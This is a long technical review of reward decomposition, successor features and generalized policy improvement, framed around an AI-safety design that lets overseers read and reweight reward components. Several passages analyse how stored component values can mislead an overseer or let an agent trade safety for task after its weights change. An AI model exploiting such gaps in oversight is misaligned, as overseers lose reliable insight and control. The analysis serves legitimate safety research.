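Learning a policy for every trade-off takes a lot of training, much of it for trade-offs nobody will ask for. An agent needs less training if it learns to predict what will happen under one or a few policies. When its goal changes, it can combine those predictions with new weights and compare its options immediately. But the predictions still describe the old policies, which limits how well the agent can pursue the new goal.

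### Horde and universal value functions

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), the oldest system on Schulman's reading list, was an attempt to represent a robot's knowledge of the world as a large set of predictions. Its small learners were called demons.

A demon learns a general value function. An ordinary value function predicts the agent's total future reward, while a general one predicts the total of any quantity the designer chooses, under any policy, until any stopping condition. To predict how long a robot can keep driving forward before it hits a wall, the designer sets the policy to always drive forward, the quantity to 1 per time step, and the stopping condition to the front sensor detecting a wall close by.

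In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps, or nearly three hours, while eight demons each learned off-policy to maximise the reading of a different sensor. All eight found nearly optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight one after another would have taken about twice as long as training them together.

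Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops. According to *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012), an earlier test with thousands of accurate predictions had covered only one policy at a time, a limit the paper aimed to overcome. But only one demon controlled Horde's robot at a time, and Horde's designers did no more than suggest ways of combining the demons' predictions. People could switch the robot from one goal to another but could not mix goals.

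A universal value function approximator replaces the many learners with one network that takes a description of the goal as an extra input. If it has trained on enough goals, it may give good values for a new one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) calls this a direct method because the network maps the goal straight to the total value. An observer can't tell from that total what makes it up. Compositional methods first learn something else, such as the component values, and then combine it with the reward.

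### New goals for a Doom player

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, trained an agent whose goal people could change after training by changing the weights on its predictions. It played Doom, a first-person shooting game, using screen images and three measurements: its ammunition, its health and the number of monsters it had killed. For every possible action, a network predicted how much each measurement would have changed 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps later. The agent multiplied these predictions by the weights, added the results and took the action with the highest sum.

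Training needed no temporal-difference learning, because the agent could wait 32 steps and compare its predictions with what had happened. In a maze full of monsters, it killed an average of 33.5 per game, compared with 5.6 for an agent trained with the standard method A3C. Part of the benefit came from predicting several measurements. In a harder version of the maze, an agent that predicted all three measurements killed 22.6 monsters, while one that predicted only kills managed 10.3.

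To test changes of goal, Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with fixed weights and two with weights chosen at random for each game. They then gave all three new weights. Each cell below shows average kills, health and ammunition at the end of a game, in that order.

| Goal in the test | Trained with fixed weights for the usual goal | Trained with random weights from 0 to 1 | Trained with random weights from −1 to 1 |
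|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal: weight 1 on kills, 0.5 each on health and ammunition | 33.6, 97.0, 83.4 | 31.5, 96.9, 92.3 | 28.9, 94.3, 49.3 |
| Kills only | 11.5, −3.7, 0.3 | 20.6, 30.0, 4.3 | 24.6, 70.9, 21.8 |
| Avoid kills: weight −1 on kills, 1 each on health and ammunition | 0.0, −2.0, 28.6 | 0.2, 4.4, 22.1 | 0.0, 83.6, 89.4 |
| Health only | 2.6, 2.7, 0.7 | 6.6, 77.8, 9.0 | 7.9, 69.6, 3.0 |

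The agents trained with random weights did almost as well on the usual goal as the agent trained for it, and much better on most new goals. The agent with fixed weights is closest to Byrnes's design because it learned separate predictions under one set of weights and people changed the weights later. When only health counted, it finished with a health of 2.7, compared with 77.8 for an agent trained on weights from 0 to 1. It had little experience of playing for health alone. Its network also took the weights as an input, so unfamiliar weights may have made its predictions worse.

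In the second row, all three agents killed fewer monsters when kills were the only goal than when health and ammunition also counted. This is probably because the agents looked less than four seconds ahead. A health kit can keep a player alive to kill more monsters later, but a four-second forecast leaves those kills out. The weight on health would have made up for this. Removing one component of a goal can therefore make an agent worse at the rest, if that component stood in for consequences the agent couldn't predict.

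*Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019) extends the method so that the agent adapts its own goals to a new task. That may improve its scores, but people then no longer control the weights.

### Successor features

Successor features cover the agent's whole future instead of a few seconds. Barreto and colleagues assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features φ (phi), which describe what happened in that step:

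r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

The successor features ψ (psi) of an action are the expected discounted totals of these features if the agent takes the action and then follows a given policy π:

ψᵢ(s, a) = E[φᵢ,₀ + γφᵢ,₁ + γ²φᵢ,₂ + …]

The value of the action under that policy is then

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a)

This is the identity from the first section with features in place of reward components, and the agent can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning in the same way. When the weights change, the agent gets the old policy's value under the new reward by multiplying each component of ψ by its new weight and adding the results. If people don't tell it the new weights, it can estimate them from the rewards it receives. Estimating them is an ordinary curve-fitting problem, and is usually much quicker than relearning the values.

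The idea goes back to the successor representation, proposed by Peter Dayan in 1993, which has one feature for each state. The agent predicts how often it will visit every state, giving later visits less weight, and can use these predictions to evaluate its policy for any reward that depends on the state. Designers therefore don't have to name all the reward components before training. For example, in the version of Deep Sea Treasure with hostile waters on one side, a submarine that predicted its visits to every square could account for a new penalty on the hostile squares immediately, while one that had learned to predict only treasure and time could not.

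### Generalized policy improvement

An agent that has stored the successor features of several policies can use them together. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) tells it to calculate the value of every action under every stored policy, using the new weights, and to take the action with the highest value found anywhere:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the value function of stored policy i. The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it may take its first action from one policy and its next from another.

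Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this agent does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. The main step of the proof is short. Let Q_max(s, a) be the highest stored value of action a. Suppose the agent takes a, makes one GPI choice in the next state s′ and then follows whichever stored policy gave the highest value. For any stored policy i, it can expect

r + γ maxₐ′ Q_max(s′, a′) ≥ r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′)) = Qᵢ(s, a)

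The inequality holds because the maximum includes the action that policy i would have chosen. Making one new choice therefore never lowers the value, and the same is true at each later step. With a single stored policy, this is the classic policy improvement theorem. With several, GPI can outperform all of them if different policies are best in different states.

Real agents only have estimates. If every stored value is within ε (epsilon) of the truth, the agent may fall short of the best stored policy by at most

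2ε / (1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.95, that is 40 times the error, and at 0.99 it is 200 times.

A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights w. It assumes that each stored policy is the best one for some earlier weights wⱼ:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

The term ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and the earlier ones, and φ_max is the largest magnitude the feature vector can have. So the agent should do well if it has already learned a policy for similar weights.

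The theorem is much less useful when people remove a component altogether. Suppose the agent has two components, each with a weight of 1, and someone sets the second weight to 0. The distance between the old and new weights is 1, so even with exact values the bound allows a shortfall of 2φ_max/(1 − γ). Under the new weights, every return lies between −φ_max/(1 − γ) and φ_max/(1 − γ), so no two policies could differ by more than that shortfall, and the theorem adds no information. Cutting the second weight from 1 to 0.9 instead would give a bound a tenth as large.

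### Tests in four rooms and on a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms and 12 objects. The objects belonged to three classes, and the reward for picking one up depended on its class. Every 20,000 steps, the agent got a new task, with new random values between −1 and 1 for the three rewards. Over 250 tasks, an agent with successor features and GPI earned on average more than twice as much as another method that also reused old policies. That other method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

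The lasting advantage depended on storing several policies. Without GPI, an agent that carried a single set of successor features from task to task started ahead of the rival method but ended up level with it. The agent with GPI stayed ahead of both. All the agents knew when a task changed and kept learning during each task, so the scores reflect further training as well as the immediate effect of new weights.

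The features didn't have to be perfect. Agents that learned their own features from data on the first 20 tasks also did well. When Barreto and colleagues added noise and irrelevant features in other runs, performance declined gradually.

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of 12 targets. The agent trained on only four of them but also got better at reaching the other eight. This is closer to Byrnes's case, because the agent had not learned policies specifically for those eight goals. But the features were based on the arm's distance from each of the 12 targets, so the designers had specified every goal before training began.

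### Removing approval

This example shows what happens when people change the reward weights of an agent that has stored only one policy. The agent earns undiscounted points for task success and for approval, written as (task, approval). Action A earns nothing at first but leads to a choice between (0, 10) and (8, 0). Action B earns (5, 2) and ends the episode.

During training, both weights are 1. The agent learns to take A and then the option that gives (0, 10), for a total of 10. Its stored values are (0, 10) for A and (5, 2) for B.

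Now its overseers set the weight on approval to zero. The agent now values A at 0 and B at 5, so it switches to B at once and gets 5 task points. It could have had 8 by taking A and then (8, 0), but its value for A is still based on choosing (0, 10) afterwards, as it did under the old weights.

A smaller change to the weight produces a better result:

| | Weight on approval 1 | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0 |
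|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value of A | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Stored value of B | 7 | 6.4 | 5 |
| What the agent does | A, then (0, 10) | A, then (8, 0) | B |
| Task points it gets | 0 | 8 | 5 |

At a weight of 0.7, A still looks better than B. When the agent reaches the second choice, it compares 8 with 0.7 × 10 = 7 and takes the 8 task points. Removing approval therefore earns fewer task points than reducing its weight by 30%.

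The middle column also shows how misleading component values can be after the weights change. An overseer who inspects the agent before it acts reads that A will bring 0 task points and 10 approval points, but the agent then takes A and gets 8 task points and 0 approval points. Its stored values, like the hospital robot's, describe a policy it no longer follows.

Storing a second policy solves both problems. Suppose the agent has also learned a policy for task success alone, under which A is worth (8, 0). With approval removed, GPI gives A the higher of the two policies' values, 0 and 8. That is more than B's 5, so the agent takes A and then (8, 0). An overseer can also see that A's value comes from the second policy and read the right prediction.

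An agent with only the first policy could also correct the value of A through further learning. If it replays a memory of taking A and calculates the target under the new weights, it finds that (8, 0) is now the better continuation and updates A's value to match. One full-sized update is enough here, but if the choice came ten steps after A, the agent would again face the delay that Byrnes wanted to avoid.

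### What this means for Byrnes's design

The first GPI theorem shows how far successor features address Byrnes's second motive, the slow response to a changed reward. If the stored values are exact, then as soon as an agent switches to new weights, it does at least as well under them as its old policy would. It may still do worse than the best policy for those weights. In the example, the agent earns 5 task points, while the old policy would earn 0 and the best policy would earn 8.

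The theorem assumes an agent that compares every possible action, whereas Byrnes's agent evaluates only the options its policy proposes. The guarantee still holds if those options include the one the agent would have chosen before, because it then picks either that option or one with a higher stored value under the new weights. If the agent acts by habit without comparing options, it does what it did before, so it still does no worse.

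This is a weak assurance for safety, since overseers change the weights because they dislike the old behaviour. It also covers only the weighted total. For example, an agent might have reward components for task, approval and safety, and an old policy that earns 0 for task and 4 for safety. Once approval is removed from the total, the agent may switch to an option that earns 5 for task and 1 for safety. The theorem allows this because the total rises from 4 to 6, even though safety falls from 4 to 1.

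The guarantee also doesn't extend to non-linear rules such as Byrnes's minimum. Suppose an agent first earns (5, 0) and then chooses between (0, 5) and (1, 1). An agent trained on the sum picks (0, 5) and ends with (5, 5), whose minimum is 5. If its overseers switch it to the minimum, it compares the minimums of the future rewards, 0 and 1, and picks (1, 1). It ends with (6, 1), so switching to the minimum has lowered the minimum from 5 to 1, even though all the agent's stored values were exact.

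### Errors where the agent has little experience

Even for weighted sums, the guarantee requires the stored values to be accurate for every state, every action and every stored policy. A small average error over the agent's past experience isn't enough. An agent rarely tries actions it considers bad, so its values for them are often the least accurate. Yet those actions may look attractive under new weights.

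Suppose the approval example also includes an action C. C actually yields (−20, 0), but the agent has rarely tried it and estimates (6, 0). The mistake does no harm during training, because C's estimated total of 6 is lower than A's 10. When approval is removed, A is worth 0, B is worth 5 and C seems to be worth 6. The agent takes C and loses 20 points, although its old policy would have scored 0.

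GPI makes such mistakes more likely as the agent stores more policies, because it always acts on the highest estimate and each policy adds more estimates that might be too high. Barreto and colleagues noted that an overestimated value may decide the action, and suggested that the agent keep updating the policies it uses so that it doesn't repeat the mistake indefinitely. On the robot arm, they also shifted all rewards to be positive, partly so that the arbitrary initial values of untrained networks wouldn't be the highest estimates.

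An agent that keeps learning corrects an overestimate only after acting on it or on something similar. That is acceptable in a simulated building but not if the first mistake is irreversible. Overseers who change the reward weights of a powerful system would want to know how much experience supports the values that now determine its actions, and the component values don't contain this information.

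### Which policies to store

The agent can't store a policy for every possible set of weights, so Barreto and colleagues suggested adding a policy only if its weights are far enough from those of the policies already stored. But distance is a crude guide. In the approval example, the best policy is to take A and then (8, 0) when the weight on approval is below 0.8, and A and then (0, 10) when it is above 0.8. Two stored policies are therefore enough for all positive weights. Taking B is never the best policy, even though an agent with one stored policy chooses it when approval is removed.

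If an agent has stored every policy on the convex hull, one of them is best for any weights, and GPI with exact values does at least as well. Algorithms that find such complete sets can therefore supply the policies GPI needs. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) combines successor features with one such algorithm to select policies for optimal transfer. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) studies which policies an agent should learn so that it can combine them for new tasks.

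A single network can replace the collection. Borsa and colleagues introduced universal successor features, in which a network takes a description of a policy as input and outputs that policy's successor features. The multi-objective network of Abels and colleagues works similarly, but it uses the same weights to select a policy and to evaluate it. Universal successor features allow these weights to differ, so the agent can evaluate its old policy with new weights or search many policies for the one that best suits those weights. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that this search takes longer as the number of policies grows, so it is not strictly instant.

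### Learned features and humanoid robots

Someone also has to choose the features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that an agent can use the rewards of its training tasks as features. The paper also extends the guarantee to new rewards that aren't exact weighted sums of the features. More recent methods learn the features from experience without using any reward.

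The best known of these methods uses forward-backward representations, which consist of two networks trained together. The backward network turns each state into a list of numbers, called its features. The forward network predicts the future totals of those features under each policy in a family. Given a reward function, the system finds the weighted sum of features that best matches it, then uses those weights to select a policy from the family.

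Researchers now call large systems of this type behavioral foundation models. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes successor features as an early example. One such model, Motivo, controls a simulated human body and, according to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), can imitate movements, reach poses and pursue combinations of rewards without training for each task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies a similar method to humanoid robots. Its model learns from simulated experience without rewards and from unlabelled recordings of movement, and people can then give it a reward to maximise or a motion to follow. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a simpler way to train such models and notes that earlier work let people prompt them with language and video.

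These systems also fall short of the best policy when they respond immediately. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a search through the family of policies after the reward is known, which improves on the immediate policy for a simulated humanoid. Di Ventura and colleagues divide the errors of such methods into inference, reward and approximation errors. A humanoid robot with learned features can have all three, but the approval example has only inference error because its rewards and stored values are exact.

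Reward error matters especially in safety applications. If the features can't express a new reward exactly, designers usually choose the weights that minimize the average squared error over the recorded experience. Suppose the new reward adds a penalty of 100 for an accident that occurs once in a million recorded steps. Ignoring the penalty adds only 100² / 1,000,000 = 0.01 to the average squared error. Unless one of the features distinguishes this accident from other events, the best fit may barely include the penalty.

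Learned features have no names, so an observer can't interpret the predictions directly. But people can write down a reward for, say, energy use, find the weights that express it in terms of the features, and multiply the predictions by those weights to get a component value for energy. They could do this even for a reward they thought of after training. The value's accuracy depends on how well the weighted features fit the reward, and the value applies only to the policy for which the network made the predictions.

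All these methods assume that the environment still responds to actions as it did in training. A robot that has learned on dry floors may have wrong successor features for wet ones, whatever its reward weights. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the second GPI theorem to cover changes in the environment as well as in the reward. Its bound adds a term that grows with the difference between the old and new environments and is zero when they are the same. On a small grid with unfamiliar combinations of rewards and movement rules, the agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. The method assumes that the new environment is a weighted mixture of known patterns of movement, so it wouldn't cover a kind of change its designers had not anticipated.

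## Using component values to explain and debug agents

The agents in the previous section used component values to switch between goals. People can also read these values to find out why an agent prefers one action to another or why its training has gone wrong.

### Explaining a single choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues, who developed the drQ update, proposed two ways to explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂. The reward difference explanation subtracts the component values of a₂ from those of a₁:

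Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for choosing a₁, and a negative difference is a reason against it. For example, a hospital robot with four reward components, each with a weight of 1, might compare its two routes like this:

| | Delivery | Approval | Collisions | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 6 | 4 | −1 | −3 | 6 |
| Short way | 11 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 5 |
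| Difference | −5 | +4 | +3 | −1 | +1 |

The robot takes the long way because it expects more approval and fewer collisions, although it will deliver more slowly and use more battery.

An agent with 20 components would produce a list too long to take in at a glance. The minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the reasons that are needed to justify the choice. To find them for the robot:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the long way, which come to 5 + 1 = 6.
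2. Take the advantages, largest first, until they outweigh that total. Approval's 4 is too little, but approval and collisions together give 7.
3. Leave out the smallest advantage selected, which is collisions. The remaining advantage is 4.
4. Take the disadvantages, largest first, until they outweigh that remainder. Delivery's 5 is enough.

The explanation is that the advantages in approval and collisions together outweigh the disadvantage in delivery. Step 4 shows that both advantages are needed, because approval alone would not outweigh delivery. The explanation leaves out the battery because it isn't needed.

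The method selects reasons by size, so it can omit a small one that people care about. If the fourth component were injuries to patients instead of battery use, the short explanation would leave out a small expected increase in injuries. If an action is better on every component, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, so both halves of the explanation are empty.

### Faults found in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that shows both explanations at any point in a recorded run, and tried it on Lunar Lander. To their surprise, the shaping rewards, the small terms that guide the lander's descent, determined almost all the choices of the agents that had learned to land. When the agent was near the landing pad and preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing, the main reasons were its speed and its distance from the pad. The researchers had expected its choices there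 to depend mostly on avoiding a crash.

Designers add shaping rewards to help an agent learn, so they would want to know that these rewards now dominate its decisions. But the explanation doesn't prove that the agent would accept a crash. If both actions lead to a safe landing, the crash component is about the same for both and cancels out in the comparison, however large the penalty for crashing.

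The component values also exposed an error in training. In the agent whose heads learned separately, some components that were penalties and could never be positive, such as the one for speed, had very large positive values. The researchers traced this to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters. Early in training, Adam could push a prediction slightly above zero. Each prediction is part of the target for the step before it, so the error could grow. The total can be positive or negative, so someone who saw only the total would have had no reason to distrust a positive value.

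### A test with non-experts

In Lunar Lander, experts studied agents they had trained themselves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether component values help people who know little about AI. The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, included no computer science students and no one who had taken an AI course.

The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on a map. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. The agent had six reward components and learned a value for each with the Sarsa version of decomposed learning. At each of 14 decision points, the participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions,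 and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw the component values of every action as bars. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005; a difference this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 200 studies if the explanations had no effect). People who saw only the bars did not do significantly better than the control group. The bars did make a significant difference when everyone who had seen them was compared with everyone who hadn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

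The bars also helped some people find a fault. The agent predicted large losses from harming its own side, even for actions that attacked an enemy. The trained agent never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option, but it had sometimes done so at random while exploring, and Sarsa had included those random attacks in its predictions. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", as the researchers called it. All eight had seen the bars, but they were only about one in eight of the people who had.

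Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's choice least accurately, and the control group predicted it most accurately. Some participants said the amount of information confused them. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At another decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars predicted wrongly, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health mattered.

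These people had up to eight minutes for most decisions in a game with four options. An overseer of a fast system with many components would have much less time for each decision, and would probably need software to pick out which decisions to examine.

### Forecasts in OpenAI Five

The prediction heads that Schulman mentioned gave people a different kind of information about OpenAI Five, a much more capable agent. OpenAI Five learned from a single reward that was the sum of more than ten parts, so it had no component values to read. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the agent's developers found it hard to infer its intentions. When one of the five heroes it controlled attacked a tower, they couldn't tell whether the agent planned to destroy the tower or was just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds.

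The developers added small networks that read the agent's internal memory and predicted whether the team would win, how each hero's wealth would rank within the team, and whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. The agent trained on 30-second segments of games that often lasted more than half an hour, so the outcome was usually unknown at the end of a segment. In those cases, the developers used the network's own prediction at that point as the training target, much as temporal-difference learning uses the value of the next state.

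*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) reports that an agent's forecasts of events in the game could reveal its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the human world champions, two heroes attacked a tower and their forecasts of destroying it rose, then fell to zero when human players chased them away. The forecasts were sometimes wrong, as when one hero narrowly escaped after its network had predicted its death.

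Raiman and colleagues also forecast rewards from kills, which is close to a component value. But their forecasts discounted later rewards more heavily than the agent did, with a horizon of about two minutes of game time, compared with about 14 minutes for the agent. A reader of the forecasts could therefore miss a long-term reason for a move.

The developers blocked the training signals of most of the forecasting networks from reaching the agent's main network, so those networks had no effect on how it learned. This makes forecasts easy to add without disturbing an agent. The forecasts could still affect play through other software. One program used the wealth forecasts to decide which heroes should buy items for the team, and another chose heroes before a game by comparing the forecast chances of winning with nearly five million possible line-ups.

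Forecasts of events complement component values. A forecast can show that a hero is about to destroy a tower, but not whether it is doing so for gold, for safety or to win the game. Component values would show which reward the hero expects, but not that the reward would come from destroying the tower.

### SAC-D

The agent closest to Byrnes's design is SAC-D, which MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI presented in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted to help developers find out why an agent was failing to learn and fix the cause, instead of changing settings by trial and error.

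SAC-D extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to push each joint of a robot. SAC trains a policy network, called the actor, and two Q-networks, called the critic. It uses the lower of the two Q-networks' predictions, because agents tend to overestimate the value of actions they favour. It also gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.

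SAC-D gives each Q-network one output per reward component and treats the bonus for variety as an extra component. In each training step, the agent:

1. takes a past experience from memory, with its vector reward
2. draws a next action a′ from the current policy
3. calculates a target for every component, yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)
4. moves each output towards its target
5. adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher weighted sum of component values.

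All the components use the same next action, so their values describe one policy, as with drQ. Designers can vary the weights during training.

This is almost the design Byrnes described a year earlier. The main difference is that a SAC-D agent acts directly from its policy network, so changing the component weights of a finished agent would have no immediate effect.

### Why a large value may not matter

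A component can make up most of an option's value and still have no effect on the agent's choice. Suppose a robot chooses its speed a, from 0 to 1, and predicts these component values:

- staying upright: 50 at any speed
- delivery: 8a
- approval: −5a², because people dislike fast robots

The total, 50 + 8a − 5a², is highest at a speed of 0.8, where staying upright contributes 50 of the 53.2. But it contributes 50 at every other speed too, so removing it wouldn't change the best speed. Without approval the robot would go at full speed, and without delivery it would stand still.

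MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define a component's influence as the change in the agent's choice when the component is removed. Ideally, they would train a new agent without it and compare the two policies. That would be expensive, so they compare only the directions in which the policy would move in one training step, with and without the component. Their formula is

Iᵢ = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is a step size. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the formula simplifies to λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ‖. A component has a lot of influence if a small change in the action changes its weighted value a lot. At the robot's chosen speed, the slopes are 0 for staying upright, 8 for delivery and −8 for approval, so delivery and approval each account for half the influence.

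The approximation can miss components that matter. Suppose a robot can steer left or right around a pillar, and the shorter route on the right leads to a staircase. The fall component is about −100 for steering right and zero for any angle to the left. When the robot steers left, a slightly different angle doesn't change the fall component, so its measured influence is zero. Yet without that component the robot would go right. A component with low influence isn't affecting small adjustments to the action, but removing it may still be unsafe.

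Influence is still useful for following an agent through a task. In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground, the reward for moving forward usually had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence when the robot was about to fall into a pit, or when it got stuck and stood still rather than fall. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues found with different agents and a different measure.

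### The measured cost

MacGlashan and colleagues compared SAC-D with SAC on eight simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander and several walking and running robots. A naive version of SAC-D, which applied SAC's update to each output, did significantly worse than SAC overall, and they found it needed two corrections.

One correction changes how SAC-D combines the predictions of its two Q-networks. The naive version takes the lower prediction for each component, which can make the total far too pessimistic. For example, if one network predicts (8, −2) for two components and the other predicts (5, 2), their totals are 6 and 7, but the lower predictions add up to 5 − 2 = 3. SAC-D instead uses all the predictions from the network with the lower total, here (8, −2).

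The other correction deals with conflicts between components during training. The outputs share most of the network's parameters, so a change that improves one prediction can make another worse. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) looks for a change that helps the worst-off component as much as possible. It usually gives less weight to components with very large errors.

The table shows how each version performed, and how fast it trained on Bipedal Walker Hardcore.

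| | Training steps per second | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 174 | the standard for comparison |
| Naive version | not reported | significantly worse overall |
| SAC-D with the first correction | 142 | similar or slightly worse on most tasks, much worse on one |
| SAC-D with both corrections | 26 | slightly better overall, but more variable |

Byrnes had expected an overhead of a few percent for about 20 values. With the first correction alone, each training step took 23% longer than with SAC, although the network had only five outputs. Those outputs add less than 2% to the number of parameters, so counting parameters, as the earlier calculation did, underestimated the overhead. With both corrections, each step took almost seven times as long.

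Some of this extra computation may be avoidable. MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose program to solve CAGrad's extra optimisation problem and say that other approaches might be faster. In very large networks, a few additional outputs should add proportionally less computation. But CAGrad also needs a separate gradient for each component, so the computation grows with the number of components even if the network is large.

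Ant, which involves a four-legged robot, was the task on which SAC-D did much worse without CAGrad. Even an untrained Ant rarely fails in a way that ends the episode, so the agent's memory contained few examples of such endings. When an episode ends, all future rewards disappear at once, and the agent's predictions for these moments were badly wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC suffered less because errors in different components partly cancel out in the total. For example, if the agent wrongly predicts 300 for moving forward and −200 for effort when both should be zero, the average squared error of the two components is 65,000, but the squared error of their total is only 10,000. When the researchers removed the endings from the task, SAC-D did about as well as SAC.

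Predictions about serious accidents might cause the same difficulty, because accidents are also rare and greatly change the expected rewards. CAGrad kept training stable in Ant by giving less weight to the components with large errors. Designers would have to check that CAGrad didn't leave the accident component poorly trained.

Byrnes also thought that separate outputs might help a network learn, but the results are mixed. They hurt in the naive version, while SAC-D with both corrections clearly beat SAC on Bipedal Walker Hardcore. SAC-D may have been at a slight disadvantage in the benchmark, since all versions used settings that other researchers had chosen for SAC. The benchmark is also weak evidence about large numbers of components, because seven of the eight tasks had only two to four and the other, Lunar Lander, had nine. MacGlashan and colleagues could not release their code or data,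 which makes the results harder to check.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also found that an agent with several heads earned about as much reward in a simulated driving task as one with a single head. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses separate values to speed up learning. It gives a robot's critic one head per component and ranks the components. If two components would update the network in conflicting directions, the method removes the part of the lower-ranked component's update that opposes the higher-ranked one's.

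*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses separate heads for completing a task and for grasping objects, and combines them with an adjustable weight when training the policy. This is meant to reduce the experience needed on a real robot, where every trial takes time. These robotics papers show that the architecture is practical outside simple games, but they use it to improve training, not to help people understand or redirect a finished robot.

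### Three repairs

MacGlashan and colleagues give three examples of using SAC-D to find and fix a problem. Ordinary training eventually produced good agents in both environments, so the examples show how the approach can be used but don't prove that it is necessary.

In the first example, an agent had learned to land in Lunar Lander, and most of its component values matched the rewards it later received. But its prediction for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, when it should have risen as the reward came closer. The researchers found that the simulator waits many steps before giving the reward, and that the agent's observations don't change during that time, so the agent couldn't tell how long it had waited. They added an input that measures how long the lander has been still, and trained new prediction networks with and without it. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings,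 the typical error was 5.61 without the input and 1.05 with it, and the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.52 without it and almost 1 with it.

In the second example, the value for a penalty again had the wrong sign. After the agent had learned to land, its value for crashing fluctuated around zero, although a crash can never earn points. The researchers capped the training target at zero and penalised the network for positive predictions, which made the values easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's landings. The problem was most pronounced when the agent had a much smaller memory than usual, so the example shows an exaggerated case.

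In the third example, a robot in Bipedal Walker Hardcore was learning to stand still. A robot that moves randomly is far more likely to fall than to walk, so it learns about falling first. Early in training, the penalty for falling had the most influence, and the predicted reward for moving forward was close to zero. To correct this, the researchers started the weight on falling at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, these robots made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps than robots with a constant weight.

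Here people read the component values, identified the component responsible for unwanted behaviour and changed its weight, much as Byrnes had imagined. But the policy was still learning and had a million steps to adapt before the weight returned to nearly its full value, so the experiment doesn't show that a fully trained agent would respond well to a sudden change. The successor-feature examples suggest it might do worse than an agent trained for the new weights.

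### From expected rewards to motives

All of this depends on having meaningful components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split a reward function's code into components and name them. This could save designers work, but people would then rely on the model's names to interpret the values, and a misleading name could make a value harder to understand than having no name at all.

Component values also explain less about a choice if the agent doesn't use them to improve its policy. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the connection between component values and the policy is weaker in methods that train the policy on the returns it actually received. PPO partly does this. Such an agent may predict only the value of each state, as the ranked robot critic from 2025 does. An observer then can't compare the component values of an action the agent took with those of one it rejected.

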